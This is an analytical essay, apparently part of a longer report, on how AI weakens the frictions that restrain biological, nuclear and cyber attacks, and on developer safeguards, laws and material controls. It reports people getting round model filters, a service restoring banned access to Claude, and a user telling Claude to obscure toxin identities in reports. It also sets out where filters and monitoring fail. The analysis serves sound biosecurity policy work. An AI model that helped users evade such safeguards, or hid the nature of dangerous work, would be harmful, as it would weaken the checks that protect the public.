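Jefferson and colleagues list five "myths" about synthetic biology, by which they mean misleading assumptions that may still contain some truth. One is that terrorists want biological weapons for mass-casualty attacks. Most violent groups have kept to guns and bombs, but friction may be one cause of their lack of interest in biological weapons, since a group has little reason to want a weapon it does not expect to be able to make. Some groups, including Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda, were interested anyway.

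### If nuclear weapons had been easy to make

A thought experiment can remove one friction and keep everything else the same, which rarely happens in history. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom starts with the physicist Leo Szilard's idea of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Bostrom imagines that a bomb had needed only everyday materials instead of uranium or plutonium, and that any inventive science student could eventually have worked out how to make one.

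Szilard would have wanted to keep this secret, but persuading other physicists to stop publishing would have meant telling them why, which would have spread the idea. If the American government had banned nuclear physics, students and professors forced out of the field would have tried to guess the reason, and some would have succeeded. Scientists abroad would have made the same discovery anyway.

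Bostrom expects that attackers would then have destroyed many cities, because even a tiny share of the world's population willing to do so would be a large number of people. He calls the people who would destroy civilisation even if it did them great harm the "apocalyptic residual". In reality only nine states have nuclear weapons and, as far as anyone knows, no terrorist group has ever had one. Bostrom gives treaties some of the credit, but concludes that "we were lucky that making nukes turned out to be hard."

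This thought experiment supports the first premise well for individuals. People in the imagined world are no more violent than real people and start with the same moral beliefs, so the difference in outcome comes from the missing friction. It is less informative about states, which have cities and armies to lose and would still have reason to fear one another.

It also cannot show that any real technology will become this easy. Bostrom's wider hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world greatly strengthens its policing or global governance. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global output for over a decade. He considers the hypothesis an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable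 to be confident that it is false.

### An example with invented numbers

AI weakens some frictions and leaves others in place, so its effect depends on how the frictions combine. The following example uses invented numbers.

Suppose a harmful project has three barriers, and one person in ten gets past each of them. If the barriers are independent, meaning that people who get past one are as likely as anyone else to get past the others, 1 attempt in 1,000 succeeds (1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10). If AI eases the first barrier so that one person in two gets past it, success is still rare, but the rate rises fivefold, to 5 in 1,000 (1/2 × 1/10 × 1/10).

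If nobody can get past the third barrier, nobody succeeds before or after the change, and AI makes no difference until something eases that barrier.

The barriers may also not be independent, because money, patience and education help with most of them. In the extreme case, the same 100 people out of 1,000 get past all three. If AI eases the first barrier so that 500 people get past it, the 400 newcomers fail at the other two, and still only 100 succeed.

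| How the barriers combine | Successes per 1,000 attempts | After AI eases the first barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 5 |
| The same people get past all three | 100 | 100 |
| Nobody gets past the third | 0 | 0 |

Real barriers probably overlap to some extent, so easing one should usually help someone trying to get past them, but less than if the barriers were independent. AI can therefore weaken an important barrier while the others hold. This is now true of nuclear weapons, since a model can help with design but cannot supply fissile material.

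*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) applies this reasoning to biology. It argues that even if models make information easier to get, an attack may remain unlikely because the later stages require equipment, materials and specialist training. The paper also reviews experiments in which people planned biological attacks on paper. Two of these, with 45 and 100 participants, compared a model with the internet alone and found no statistically significant benefit from the model. The models dated from 2024 or earlier, so these results are now mainly of historical interest. The reasoning about later stages still holds as long as models give little help with them.

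Nobody knows the true success rate at any of these barriers. Experts cited by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) said that AI's contribution is hard to measure because biological data are uncertain and laboratory work relies on tacit knowledge. The second premise is therefore much easier to test for software, where researchers can count completed tasks, than for biology.

### Attempts, success and severity

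The risk depends on the success rate, the number of attempts, and the damage each success does, which Kempkey and colleagues multiply together in their formula for terrorism.

A friction that affects the chance of success can also affect the number of attempts, because people consider their chances before they start. In the invented example with independent barriers, ten attempts a year would lead to one success per century on average. After AI eases the first barrier, there would be one every 20 years. If the project then looked more promising and twice as many people tried, there would be one every ten years.

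Other frictions act more directly on one part of the formula. Fear of blowback and the risk of approaching an informer discourage attempts, while the difficulty of moving bulky materials limits the damage a small group can do even if its weapon works.

The more severe the harm, the lower the other two numbers must be for the world to be safe. Bostrom compares two imaginary technologies that each take five semi-skilled people a year of work. If the result is one bulky nuclear bomb, he thinks most cities might well survive. If it is a disease that kills billions after a single release, he expects it to destroy civilisation within a few years, because only one group has to succeed. Remaining frictions that are adequate against the bomb would be far too weak against the disease.

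*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report from the research organisation GovAI, uses a longer formula of the same kind to estimate the risk of epidemics that individuals or very small groups cause on purpose. Righetti puts the present chance of one at 0.15% a year. If AI enables another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus and also helps attackers plan, and nobody adds safeguards, the estimate rises to about 1% a year, and expected deaths rise from about 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The death figures are averages over many years, nearly all of them with no such deaths and a very few with a great many.

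The estimates are uncertain because no such epidemic has happened. Righetti's 90% range is 0.02% to 1.4% before the change and 0.15% to 13% after it. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work, and their median estimates were similar, at 0.1% and 0.6%. The size of the increase is probably more reliable than either figure alone, because many of the same uncertain assumptions affect both.

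One such assumption is the number of people who already have the skills. Righetti's model starts with 89,000 people who could carry out the technical work, while Peppin and colleagues cite estimates of only 30,000 with the necessary skills and access to materials. In Righetti's model, AI raises the number about elevenfold, to 981,000, but the chance of an epidemic rises only about sevenfold because Righetti assumes people without specialist training are less likely to try.

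The result also depends on AI helping that much. The 2025 laboratory trial found no sign of a ten-percentage-point gain among novices, although models have improved since.

### The warnings since the 1980s

According to *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, each major innovation since the 1980s, including synthetic biology, DNA synthesis and the gene-editing tool CRISPR, has prompted warnings that biological weapons would soon be within anyone's reach. Forecasts of terrorism have a similar history. Righetti cites a 2005 survey in which experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50%. Insurgents in Iraq did add chlorine to truck bombs during that period, but the explosions caused most of the deaths.

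If the earlier warnings were false alarms, the warning about AI may be another. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who wrote the article on de-skilling, argues that exaggerated fears led to expensive and ineffective biosecurity programmes after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and can restrict useful research.

This record is strong evidence against confident warnings of disaster, but only weak evidence against more modest ones. If four earlier technologies had each carried a one-in-two chance of leading to a disaster, the chance of getting through all four safely would have been about 6%. If each had carried a one-in-ten chance, which would still be a serious risk, the chance of getting through all four would have been about 66%.

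The earlier warnings may also have been right that biology was getting easier. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* states that the cost and expertise needed to develop biological weapons have fallen sharply for nearly a century. If so, something else kept attacks rare, such as the need for tacit knowledge or helpers, or a lack of interest. The warnings were also partly right about states, since the Soviet weapons programme took up genetic engineering.

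*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 essay, objects that this kind of reasoning from past predictions, taken to its limit, would imply that no change can ever be larger than those before it. The objection is logically fair, but it gives no reason to think that AI is the exception.

A better reason is that AI acts on a different friction. Cheaper DNA synthesis and gene editing gave skilled people better tools, whereas an AI model can try to explain to a beginner why an experiment failed. Researchers can also test the warning about AI in uplift trials, so it depends less on analogies with earlier technologies. So far, these trials have found large gains on written tasks and at most modest gains in the laboratory.

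### Slow adoption and downstream defences

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that society will have time to adapt to AI. They compare AI to electricity, which transformed the economy but brought factories little gain for nearly 40 years, until their owners redesigned them around it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but its use amounted to at most 3.5% of working hours. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explain that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

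Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the main defences against misuse have to be downstream of the model, where attackers use its output. Whether a request is harmful often depends on facts the model does not have. A request for a persuasive email, for example, could be for marketing or fraud. Rules strict enough to stop the fraudster would also stop the marketer, and an attacker can divide a harmful project into harmless-looking requests. An email filter, by contrast, can catch a fraudulent message whether a person or a model wrote it. For biological weapons, they would concentrate on the stages where an attacker has to buy things and suppliers can screen the orders. They accept that a model's refusals can still hinder casual attackers.

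The argument about context is convincing, and it fits several of the misuse cases that Anthropic reported in 2026, in which users hid their purpose or spread the work over many sessions. The argument from slow adoption is less reassuring. A hospital adopts a new system slowly because it has to test the system, satisfy regulators and retrain staff. A criminal can skip these steps and tolerate many failures. Downstream defences, however, depend on hospitals, local councils and small companies, which change slowly. Slow adoption may therefore give attackers an advantage, as it seems to have done in the autumn of 2026, when AI-assisted hackers exploited weaknesses that organisations had long known how to fix.

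In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity, and call for investment in defences against specific risks, including biological ones.

Two months later, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) said they expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. They still think that human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects, and they call resilience the most neglected defence. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and on open-ended ones. If that gap persists, frictions should weaken first in work such as hacking, where it is easy to tell whether an attempt succeeded, and later in the long, open-ended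 work of running a weapons programme.

The main reply is that AI may ease several frictions at once. Harvard's Belfer Center notes that the same AI tools can reduce the expertise, time, cost and number of attempts needed to design or manufacture biological weapons. In the invented example, easing one of three independent barriers raised the success rate from 1 to 5 in 1,000. Easing all three by the same amount raises it to 125 in 1,000 (1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2). If the same people get past every barrier, easing one has no effect, but easing all three raises the rate from 100 to 500 in 1,000. Studies that examine one friction at a time can therefore miss most of the danger.

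An attacker who cannot get past one barrier still fails, even if AI makes all the others easier to overcome. The argument that AI removes the restraints is therefore strongest for hacking, where AI helps with nearly every stage, and weakest for nuclear weapons. Biological weapons are in between, because models can help with advice and planning but an attacker still needs materials and practical skill.

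*AI is Not Normal Technology* calls biosecurity the most concrete catastrophic risk from AI. It argues that slow adoption "tells you about institutions, not about the thing being adopted". That is true, but whether people have time to prepare depends on institutions as well as the technology. The essay accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be right for different reasons. Both sides want stronger defences and disagree mostly about whether there will be time to build them.

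### Whether replacements appear by themselves

Some restraints develop without a plan. No government designed the nuclear taboo, and the United States resisted legal limits on first use for decades. But Tannenwald, in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, attributes the taboo's growth partly to a worldwide grassroots movement against nuclear weapons. The taboo developed only after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and took years to become strong. Such taboos are slow to build and do little to restrain people who reject them.

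Companies also replace some lost frictions out of self-interest. Software companies repair flaws because their customers expect it, and banks pay for their own security. Governments do not have to order any of this, so the fourth premise is too strong if it means that only public policy can replace a lost friction. But these measures mainly protect those who pay for them. Protection against an epidemic benefits everyone, including people who contribute nothing, so companies have much less reason to provide it.

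AI may also create new frictions, because some people will hesitate to use an agent that might attack strangers. But this fault also troubles ordinary customers, so developers have a strong reason to fix it, and the friction will probably weaken as models become more reliable.

A society that loses an important friction may also rush to replace it with drastic controls. In Bostrom's imagined world, governments respond to the first destroyed cities by confiscating common materials, paying informers, raiding homes and monitoring everyone's communications. He calls this the optimistic scenario, because in the pessimistic one law and order collapses. He also suggests more limited measures for biology, such as background checks on staff in some laboratories and leaving DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies. He thinks protections against some technologies would have to be in place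 before anyone discovered them.

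## Safeguards in AI systems

When AI weakens a friction, the model's developer is often the first able to replace it, because the developer decides what the model will do and for whom. Developers mainly use five safeguards, and each serves roughly the same purpose as an older restraint.

| Restraint that AI weakens | Safeguard | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Helpers may refuse | Trained refusal | The developer trains the model to decline harmful requests |
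| Experts are scarce | Filters | Separate software blocks answers on dangerous topics |
| Professional training takes years of supervised work | Vetted access | The developer checks who users are before giving them a less restricted model |
| Helpers may inform | Monitoring and bans | The developer looks for signs of misuse and closes accounts |
| The technology itself is scarce | Withheld release | The developer keeps a model from the public |

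Older restraints, such as the shortage of virologists, held back every would-be attacker, whereas an AI safeguard covers only the models of the company that adopts it. Some users also bypass it.

### Refusals and filters

Refusal is built into the model, whereas a filter, or classifier, is a smaller AI system that checks users' requests and the model's answers. A filter can block an exchange even when the model would have answered, and the developer can change the filter without retraining the model.

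In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, the February 2026 study in which models made novices far more accurate on difficult biology questions, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards.

The figure is based on participants' self-reports, not a count of blocked requests. Developers might be happy for a model to answer some of the test questions, so an easy answer was not always a failure of the safeguards. Participants could also use several companies' models, so strict safeguards on one model would hardly have slowed them down.

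The models dated from 2025, when safeguards were looser. According to Anthropic, its tests that year showed that its models were far from able to help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. Its safeguards therefore focused on keeping novices from recreating known weapons. No one seems to have published a comparable figure for the stricter filters of late 2026.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company made its safeguards stricter. Anthropic's tests indicated that Claude Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, so the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. When the filter detects a biology question, it passes the request to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology.

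Anthropic's biology filter for Claude Fable 5 blocked many harmless questions. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that the blocking became a running joke and that some users' sessions stopped mid-task. Even after Anthropic relaxed the filter in August, one observer joked that the model "still refuses to answer how babies are made".

For the August change, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the filter should block, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, and retrained the filter on new examples. In its tests, about 85% fewer biology requests went to the weaker model. Most of the benefit went to patients, students and doctors. The filter still blocks virology, toxicology and the design of molecules, and Anthropic accepts that this makes Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

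The 85% figure also covers only one kind of mistake, blocking harmless requests. A developer can always reduce that mistake by letting the filter miss more harmful requests. Anthropic says it verified that the new filter still generally catches harmful and dual-use research content, but it did not publish how much the filter misses. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the improvement came from better accuracy and how much from a more permissive filter.

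Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the next version's cybersecurity filters interrupt programmers about 60% less often per session, partly because the model is allowed to search for software flaws, though not to write programs that exploit them. Two outside organisations tested these filters, and Anthropic has found no evidence of a way round them that it would rate as critical. That is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that no such way exists.

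Amazon retested its unreleased model after training it further and changing the filters, and the results are some evidence that safeguards reduce uplift. But a filter makes expertise scarce again only on the topics its developer has listed, and only for people who can't get the same answer elsewhere.

### Vetted access

Professional training gives people skills, but also a career to lose and colleagues who might notice odd behaviour. An AI model can provide some of the skills without these restraints. Limiting access to vetted users is meant to partly restore them.

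Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5.1. Mythos 5.1 has filters suited to professional work, and Anthropic offers it only to vetted people and organisations, through one programme for cybersecurity and another for the life sciences. Anthropic developed the life sciences programme with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by the time it announced the model.

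This is the main remedy for scientists whose work the public filters block, but at launch it was open only to a set of American organisations. Anthropic said it was working with the government to admit others, including partners abroad. Until then, a vaccine researcher in another country has to use a weaker model, however good their reasons.

Identity checks establish who someone is but not what they intend. Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters, would presumably have passed them, and many of the young scientists who joined Aum Shinrikyo might have too.

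An employer's good reputation can also mislead. Anthropic points out that most researchers at the Soviet organisation Biopreparat thought they were doing basic or defensive work. They could have honestly answered any question about their intentions while helping to build a weapon.

Vetting should work much better against anonymous beginners, who have no laboratory or employer to name. Users who have given their names also have more reason to fear being caught.

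### Monitoring and the five biological cases

A filter that checks each exchange separately can miss a project whose individual requests look harmless, as happened with part of the Yemeni missile cell's work. Monitoring can cover everything an account has done over several weeks, which is closer to what an informer inside a plot would know.

In its September 2026 misuse report, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could help develop biological weapons. Anthropic believes it is the first company to publish such evidence about its own service. The scientists were in places where Anthropic does not offer its models, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them meant harm.

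Two cases involved gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties. In the first, a filter blocked requests for help with a grant application about chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. The application appeared to come from civilian researchers, but a military institute would do the work. That combination led Anthropic to investigate, and it found a service supplying Claude to dozens of life scientists.

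In the second case, a researcher at a credible institution exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Filters on Anthropic's stronger models kept the researcher on its weakest ones, which mostly gave clerical help with planning and data. Anthropic considers the benefit limited and much smaller than a stronger model would have given. This is the best evidence among the five cases that filters make a difference, although it rests on the company's own judgment.

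In the third case, Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a complete grant application on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The filter did not intervene, because the application was about weakening a virus. But the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen one.

The last two cases concerned venoms and toxins. One researcher was looking for new painkillers using methods that could also lead to paralysing agents. The other was redesigning toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. The filter let most of this through by design, because Anthropic had built it to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and these were trained scientists working on new substances.

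Anthropic concluded that nobody can reliably identify a user's intent in such technical fields, and that in them "a classifier cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm". It banned the accounts, but in the last two cases the stated reason was that the users had broken its rules on where people may use Claude. Anthropic could therefore ban them without having to judge their research, but those rules would not have justified a ban if the same scientists had worked in a country that Anthropic serves.

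The bans also did not end the research. In the chikungunya case, Anthropic closed the accounts and shared its findings with the authorities and other AI companies. The people running the service were back within days, and Claude later helped to edit the project's results. Unlike a human informer, who can lead the police to a suspect, a ban only takes away a tool, which a state-backed laboratory can replace.

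Monitoring nevertheless gave Anthropic, and the governments it told, an early view of research they might not otherwise have known about. When the company reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions in hostile states, it found about 35 research projects. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable dual-use potential. Experts have to tell them apart, so monitoring depends on the kind of scarce labour that the models are replacing.

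Monitoring for misuse also depends on records, which many customers do not want a supplier to keep. Anthropic is introducing a system for businesses that lets the customer store the data and, by default, carry out any human review. This should satisfy a bank that wants to protect its clients and catch a dishonest employee. It offers less protection if the bank's managers are involved in the misuse, because the reviewers work for them.

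Anthropic now thinks the only safe course for advanced biology is to combine filters on the most dangerous topics with access for verified users. This is a reasonable response to its five cases, but the hard decision is now about the applicant rather than the request, because someone still has to decide whether even a real scientist at a real institute should have the model.

### Withholding a model

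A developer that doubts its other safeguards can withhold a model from the public. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes a November 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier (most capable) models until it could improve its misuse filters, which it had found "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Anthropic had also restricted its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring.

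The statement is good evidence about the state of filters in late 2026, because the delay costs the company money. It does not contradict Anthropic's claim in September that its filters were robust on the topics they were designed to cover. A filter that is adequate for one model may not be for a stronger one, because the stronger model gives more help with each harmful request the filter misses. Unlike a shortage of human experts, filters therefore have to improve as fast as the models do to remain effective.

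Withholding a model is the bluntest of the five safeguards. While it lasts, it stops nearly all outside misuse of the model and all outside benefit from it, including help for people who defend computer networks or develop medicines. It also leaves a powerful system in very few hands, which Davidson and colleagues describe as one route to a seizure of power.

A pause by one company also does not restrict its competitors' models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that responsible practices spread because good staff and customers favour companies that adopt them, and competitors then take an interest. Some practices may spread this way, but it is harder to see why one that requires a company to give up sales would spread quickly.

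### How far behind open-weight models are

None of the five safeguards works reliably once a developer has published a model's weights, because the developer can no longer supervise how people use the model. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is one of the few protections that remain in the published files, though someone who has the material could train the model on it. The protection from safeguards on closed models therefore depends partly on how long open-weight models take to catch up.

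Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones on an index that combines many tests of general ability. The lag is the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the lag was 93 days for the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, and 177 days for the best American one, Amazon Ergo.

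The lag also depends on when it is measured, because it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released it on 4 November. Earlier leading open-weight models, such as Llama 3.1 405B (71 days) and DeepSeek-R1 (130 days), were mostly two to six months behind at release. The recent figures are within that range, so the gap has not obviously narrowed or widened.

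The gap seems to be larger in hacking. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research organisation Epoch AI, put it at six to seven months in October. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, identified GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the leading open-weight model on Epoch's index of hacking ability. The October figure predates Kimi K3.1 Pro, which may have narrowed the gap.

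Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, a model whose help with research biology Anthropic still restricts, on an index of general ability. This does not show that Kimi is equally good at biology, because the index can hide differences between subjects as large as those in Kimi K3's results on drone software and on locating people. The scores do suggest that restrictions on a public model give months, not years, before people can download a model of similar overall ability.

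Raschka counts only publicly available models and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The lag behind the strongest existing models is therefore probably longer, and withholding models lengthens it. The delay helps if others use it to prepare, but it did not prevent the rise in attacks in autumn 2026, some of which used cheap open models.

Developers can shorten the lag through distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers. This is a normal technique when the other model's owner agrees. Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses, says that seven Chinese laboratories have distilled Claude without permission since February 2026. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba and more than 23 million to Moonshot.

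According to Anthropic's research, a model trained on answers copied from another model can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even if those answers contain little about either subject. The original model's safeguards do not carry over to the new model. Anthropic saw no attempts to copy Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the public cannot use, so withholding a model may also make it harder to imitate.

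### What the law requires

Laws in three American states and the European Union now require large developers to deal with catastrophic misuse, but leave most decisions about safeguards to the companies.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with very large amounts of computing power. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. These risks include expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the law protects employees who raise concerns.

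New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires a published framework. It gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the news site The Paypers. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

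None of the three specifies which topics a developer should filter, how many harmful requests a filter may miss, whom to vet or when to hold back a model. A company can break California's law by ignoring its own framework, but the company writes that framework. Audits should make it harder for a company to break its commitments, but they will do less about a framework that commits the company to little.

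The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce any risks serious enough to affect the Union as a whole, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply and covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. The European Commission can fine developers and, if necessary, require them to restrict or withdraw a model. These duties also apply to the most capable open-weight models, but withdrawing one does not delete the copies people have already downloaded.

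There is a separate gap in the safeguards for smaller, specialised models. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a warning from researchers at six universities that developers often release new biological models without basic safety assessments. Many of these models are probably too small, and their developers too poor, for the main duties in the state laws to apply.

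As of September 2026, AI companies consulted federal officials voluntarily, according to Bettelheim and Owens. Amodei has since proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would limit how fast developers can advance. Johnson writes that a federal body could receive the power to decide when a pause is necessary. For now, Anthropic can end its pause whenever it decides its filters are good enough.

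## Safeguards outside AI systems

Controls on materials, equipment and orders apply to anyone who needs them, including someone running an unfiltered AI model on a private computer. Some preserve an existing friction, and others replace one that technology has already weakened.

### Coded locks on nuclear weapons

The United States deliberately replaced a lost friction in the 1960s, when it began putting coded locks on its nuclear weapons. In 1946 it had nine atomic bombs, each of which weighed about five tons and took a team of specialists roughly two days to assemble. These frictions, along with the deliberate safeguard of civilian custody from 1947, meant that an officer who wanted to use a bomb without permission would have needed a great many people to cooperate.

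By 1962 the United States had more than 25,000 nuclear weapons, most of them held by the armed forces. Many were small enough for a fighter aircraft or an artillery gun, and newer designs could be used at short notice. Thousands were in Europe, some on the aircraft of allied air forces. Members of Congress who toured the bases in 1960 found places where a lone American sentry with a rifle was the main obstacle to an unauthorised take-off.

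President John F. Kennedy stopped sending more nuclear weapons to NATO allies until there were plans to lock them. Officials were worried about "an Ally seizing a weapon" and "a psychotic attempt to fire one", as quoted by the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents. In the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), Kennedy committed the government to buying locks for every nuclear weapon assigned to NATO commands, whether American or allied forces would use it.

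The lock, called a permissive action link, keeps a weapon from arming until someone enters a code that higher authorities hold. It replaced some of the protection that bulk and slow assembly had provided, since a few people in possession of a weapon could no longer use it by themselves. Two days of assembly delayed everyone equally, including a president, but the lock mainly delays people who don't have the code, so it does nothing to restrain a president.

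The military was reluctant to adopt code locks for nuclear weapons, known as permissive action links. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness, and the locks' developers dropped an earlier name, "prescribed action link", partly because "permissive" sounded less restrictive. The Navy's weapons at sea went without the locks because they were unlikely to be captured and it was hard to send codes to submarines. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, later wrote that the Air Force had for years set a launch code for its Minuteman missiles to a row of zeros to avoid delaying a launch. The Air Force denied this. If Blair was right, people quietly disabled a safeguard they found inconvenient, which they could not have done with a physical obstacle such as the weight of a five-ton bomb.

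As far as anyone knows, nobody has ever set off a nuclear weapon without authority. That was also true before the weapons had locks, so it is hard to say how much the locks contributed. Installing them was at least feasible, because one government owned all the weapons and could pay for the locks. Most dual-use equipment belongs to companies and universities in many countries, and governments have to persuade or compel them to add similar safeguards.

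### Nuclear inspections

Fissile material is hard to make, but this restrains terrorists only if they cannot steal or buy it. The country that holds the material is mainly responsible for guarding and counting it.

International inspections check the countries themselves. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) requires a state to report what nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors compare the reports with their own measurements, and leave seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. Nearly every state without nuclear weapons has to accept this under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and Britain, which the treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states, accept IAEA inspections only at civilian sites they have volunteered. Their own laws still require civilian operators to account for their material. The European Union has its own inspectors, whose checks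 on civilian material are mandatory even in France, the only EU member with nuclear weapons.

After its inspectors missed Iraq's secret enrichment programme, the IAEA introduced an additional agreement in 1997 that lets them ask about undeclared activities and visit more places. Most countries have adopted it, but it is voluntary.

Inspectors can report violations but not stop them, and a government can shut them out. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, which reported that November that it could no longer keep track of the country's enriched uranium. Still, inspections of known material depend on where the uranium is, so they work equally well however much people can learn about weapons from AI. AI would weaken them if it helped engineers build enrichment plants small enough to hide.

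### Export controls

Governments also require companies to get a licence before they sell certain goods abroad. Groups of supplier countries agree on what to control. One formed after India's nuclear test in 1974, and another, the Australia Group, after Iraq used chemical weapons in the 1980s. The groups' decisions don't bind their members, but the United States, Britain and the EU require licences by law for listed dual-use goods, and a 2004 UN Security Council resolution obliges every country to have effective controls.

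Smugglers have often evaded export controls. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, for example, ran a network that supplied uranium enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The controls have a mixed record if their purpose is to keep such goods out of the wrong hands altogether.

In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, the biodefence scholar Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that export controls disrupt a covert programme even if it eventually gets the equipment and materials it needs. A programme that cannot order openly has to collect these from many sources. The parts may not fit together or suit the work, so its staff have to do more research and experiments to make them usable. This exposes gaps in their knowledge and can delay or stop the programme. On her account, export controls therefore increase the tacit knowledge a team needs, because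 mismatched equipment takes more of it to use than a matching set. She recommends more help for countries whose controls are weak or non-existent.

This fits the long delay at Stepnogorsk, but AI could weaken the effect. A model that helps engineers combine unsuitable parts would make buying them piecemeal less of a handicap, and the Moscow procurement manager had already used Claude to reduce the paperwork. Controls also do little against a state that can make the equipment itself, or a small group that can get what it needs from an ordinary shop.

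### A treaty without inspectors

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons but has no system for checking that its members comply. The treaty banning chemical weapons, in force since 1997, has its own inspectors.

Biological materials are harder to inspect than uranium or chemicals. An inspector can weigh uranium and compare the result with the records, but organisms multiply, so a count of what is in the freezer today proves little. A building used to make biological weapons may also make vaccines. Since 1915, 44 countries have been suspected of pursuing biological weapons, and it has been very difficult to establish which of them did.

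Negotiations on a verification system collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. It argued that inspections would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of its drug companies and biodefence laboratories. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that even the threat of an inspection disrupts a programme, so inspections don't have to catch anyone. She argues that such interruptions are especially damaging in biology because the organisms are sensitive to changes in their environment.

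That answers the first American objection well, but not the second. It is uncertain how much inspections help. American and British experts visited Soviet biological facilities in January 1991, and the programme continued afterwards. Iraq was inspected for years, and investigators who searched it after the 2003 invasion found no evidence that it had resumed making biological weapons, but sanctions and bombing had also weakened the country. Inspections probably delay a determined state without stopping it. They would not reach a small group in a private building, so stopping such a group is a job for the police.

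### Screening orders for DNA

Someone who wanted a dangerous virus used to need a sample, from nature or from a laboratory that kept one. In 2002 researchers made poliovirus from chemically synthesised genetic material, showing that a sample was no longer strictly necessary. Companies now make DNA to order and ship it to laboratories around the world. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how private organisations responded in the mid-2000s by developing screening software that suppliers could choose to use.

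The supplier screens each order by comparing the sequence with a list of sequences linked to dangerous organisms or toxins, and by checking that the customer has a legitimate use for it. This partly restores the old difficulty of getting a sample, but only for people without a good reason to have one.

The American government made this a condition of its research funding in 2024. According to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from the health department's preparedness agency, scientists with federal life-science grants had to buy from suppliers that screened. A presidential order of May 2025 then told officials to revise or replace the rules, and the replacement came out on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit, analyses it in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone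 else?*

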